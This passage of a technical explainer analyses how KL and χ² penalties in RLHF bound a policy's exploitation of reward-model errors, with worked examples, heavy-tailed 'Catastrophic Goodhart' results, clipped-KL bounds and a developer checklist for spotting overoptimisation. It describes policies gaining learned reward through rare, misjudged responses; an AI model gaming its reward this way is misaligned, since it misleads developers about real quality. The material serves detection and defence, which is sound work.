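E_π|Δ| ≤ √(1 + χ²(π‖π_ref)) · √(E_ref[Δ²]).

The last factor is the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's responses, and the factor before it, the amplification factor, limits how much that error can grow under π. The KL divergence gives no such limit. In the earlier example, where a response has probability one in a billion under the reference policy and one in five under π, the divergence is only 3.6, but the amplification factor is about 6,300.

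Now put a penalty of weight b on χ². Let ε be the typical error and x = √(1 + χ²). The most that a policy can gain from overestimated rewards, after paying the penalty, is

xε − b(x² − 1) ≤ ε²/(4b) + b.

With b = ε/2, the right side is ε, however far the policy moves. The penalty is therefore a form of pessimism that doesn't need a separate uncertainty estimate. Huang and colleagues also add a KL term, which keeps every probability positive and allows DPO-style training. The optimal policy's likelihood ratio is then at most of order 1 + η instead of exp(η). The mean-reward update for neural networks uses the same mixture of penalties.

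Their example has a common response with probability 1/2 and reward 1/2, and two rare responses with probability 1/(2n) each. One rare response has reward 1, while the other and all the remaining responses have reward 0. With n labelled pairs, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then confuse the two. The table shows the result for n = 1,000.

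| Penalty | η | Common response | Bad rare response | Reward lost against always giving the common response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 7 | 94.0% | 3.1% | 0.030 |
| KL | 20 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.478 |
| KL and χ² | 20 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.003 |

The KL penalty does best here at η of about 7, but still loses ten times as much reward as the mixed penalty. With a more elaborate construction, Huang and colleagues show that DPO's loss at its best temperature shrinks exponentially more slowly with n. For their own method, the loss in reward against any chosen policy is of order √(C/n), where C is 1 + χ² for that policy. This bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the Bradley-Terry reward range.

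If the learner had picked the right rare response, the mixed penalty would still have raised its probability only to 0.5%. The χ² penalty lets the policy compete with policies that the data cover, but it slows the discovery of good responses outside the data.

In the second row, the common response falls from 50% to 4%, and the other labelled responses become rarer too. This is a warning sign, because when training makes both the preferred and the rejected responses in the dataset less likely, the probability has gone to responses that nobody has judged.

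The fast-rate results for pessimistic scores partly address this critique because they require the data to cover only the optimal policy. In the example at η = 20, the plug-in policy has a regularised loss of 0.96. Discounting the scores of both unseen responses to zero reduces the loss to 0.16, and the policy then almost always gives the common response. The weakness therefore comes from combining a KL penalty with an unadjusted score. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) also uses pessimism and extends the 1/ε rate to the forward KL, where the usual mean-value argument does not apply.

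But pessimism requires an estimate of uncertainty, which is hard to get for a neural network. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that a χ² penalty can make this estimate unnecessary. For penalties built from a strongly convex function, which include χ² but not KL, the plug-in policy needs only about η log N/ε labels and no coverage condition. This guarantee is for the χ²-penalised objective, under which rare responses matter little because the optimal policy seldom gives them.

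### Heavy-tailed errors

These results require bounded scores. A score has a heavy tail when the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, for such scores, some policies have both an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

The construction raises the probability of a score above t to c/t. This adds about c to the average, at a cost in KL of about

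(c/t) log((c/t)/P(score > t)).

Suppose P(score > t) = 1/t² and c = 1. The KL divergence from the reference is about 0.007 at t = 1,000 and 0.000014 at t = 1,000,000. If P(score > t) is exp(−t) instead, the divergence stays near 1. With a heavy-tailed score, the normalising constant Z is infinite for every η, so no softmax policy exists. If the extreme scores are errors, a policy that favours them gains reward without becoming any better than the reference.

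Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the average true quality without limit if true quality has no upper limit and is independent of the error, and both are light-tailed. They doubt that independence holds in practice.

Their tests on two open reward models mostly suggested light-tailed rewards, with one ambiguous result for random tokens. An adversarial search also found no way to raise the average reward much at a small KL divergence. Giving the search's best input a probability of 1% would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. But samples of 16,000 and 30,000 texts provide little evidence about events rarer than one in 30,000, and a light-tailed reward does not strictly imply a light-tailed error.

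The warning sign is an average reward that rises while the KL divergence barely moves, with most of the rise coming from a few responses. Capping each response's reward, or using win probabilities, prevents the unlimited case. Applying a bounded function to the average reward does not help, because the policy can still reach nearly the maximum through rare extreme scores. Capping the KL divergence does not help either, because the policy can shift probability to the same extreme responses while staying under the cap. A bounded reward can still be wrong, as in the example with two rare responses.

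### Clipped penalties and shifting rewards

Training code often clips the log ratio log(π/π_ref) to lie between −τ and τ, which reduces noise. With τ = 5 and β = 0.04, the penalty on a response is at most βτ = 0.2, however much more common the response becomes. The penalty stops growing once the response is about 150 times as likely as under π_ref, and the softmax formula then does not describe the optimum.

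Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the objective that a developer measures and the true J of the same policy. With m prompts, k responses to each and scores between 0 and 1, the gap is at most the sum of

- a sampling error, (1 + 2βτ)a, where a = √(log(4/δ)/(2m)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2mk));
- a reward-shift error, √(1 + χ²) times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution;
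- a clipping error, β times the average amount by which the log ratio exceeds the threshold in size.

Sampling more responses reduces only the sampling error. The bound is linear in the reward error and contains no exp(η), so it can remain useful at high temperatures. However, it limits only the error in the developer's estimate of a policy's value, and a policy whose value is estimated accurately may still be far from optimal.

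The best threshold clips a fraction 2a of the responses. With four responses per prompt and δ = 0.05, this fraction is 14% for 1,000 prompts and 4.4% for 10,000. Tang and colleagues also recommend collecting preference labels closer to the current policy, which reduces the χ² factor.

### An ordered checklist

The checks below run from the cheapest to the most expensive.

1. Compute η from β, the reward range and any standardisation, and add it up over resets. Decide whether J or the average reward is the target.
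2. Measure the unclipped KL divergence to the original reference. If it exceeds η times the gain in learned reward, the policy is worse than the reference even on the learned objective.
3. Train several reward models on different samples of the labels, and measure how much they disagree on the current policy's responses. Subtract each model's average for the prompt first, since constant errors are harmless. For small errors, η/2 times the remaining variance estimates the loss.
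4. Weight each labelled reference response by w = π/π_ref and compute the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². It is roughly the number of labels divided by 1 + χ². Also check that the weights average about 1.
5. Collect fresh labels on new responses from both the current and the reference policy.

The average weight in step 4 can reveal a failure that the effective sample size doesn't. In the second row of the rare-response table, the labelled data contain only common responses, some with nearly equal weights and the rest with almost none. The effective sample size is about half the data, which seems adequate, but the average weight is 0.04, so 96% of the policy's probability lies on responses absent from the sample. A low effective sample size is common for long texts because their weights vary so much. It doesn't prove that the reward model is wrong, because the model may generalise well.

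A hypothetical chat model is trained with β = 0.04 on a learned reward between 0 and 1, without standardisation. Then η is 25, so the bounds with exp(η) are useless, and the fast rate helps only for losses below 0.04. The learned reward has risen from 0.45 to 0.75, and the KL divergence is 6. The penalty is 6/25 = 0.24, so the learned objective has improved by 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06.

The predictions of five reward models have a standard deviation of 0.03 on the reference policy's responses and 0.08 on the current policy's. The estimated loss is 12.5 × 0.08² = 0.08, more than the whole improvement. This estimate is rough, because η times the typical error is 2, but it justifies paying for new labels. The 2,000 labelled responses have an effective sample size of 5 and an average weight of 0.3, which also supports getting new labels.

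The developer then buys 400 ratings for each policy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each set. The average true reward is 0.45 for the reference and 0.60 for the current policy, so the gain is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.02. Half the apparent gain came from error in the reward model. The run has still succeeded if the target is average reward, but if the target is J, the current policy is worse than the reference by 0.09. In that case the developer should return to an earlier checkpoint, add the new ratings to the reward model's data and train again with a heavier penalty.
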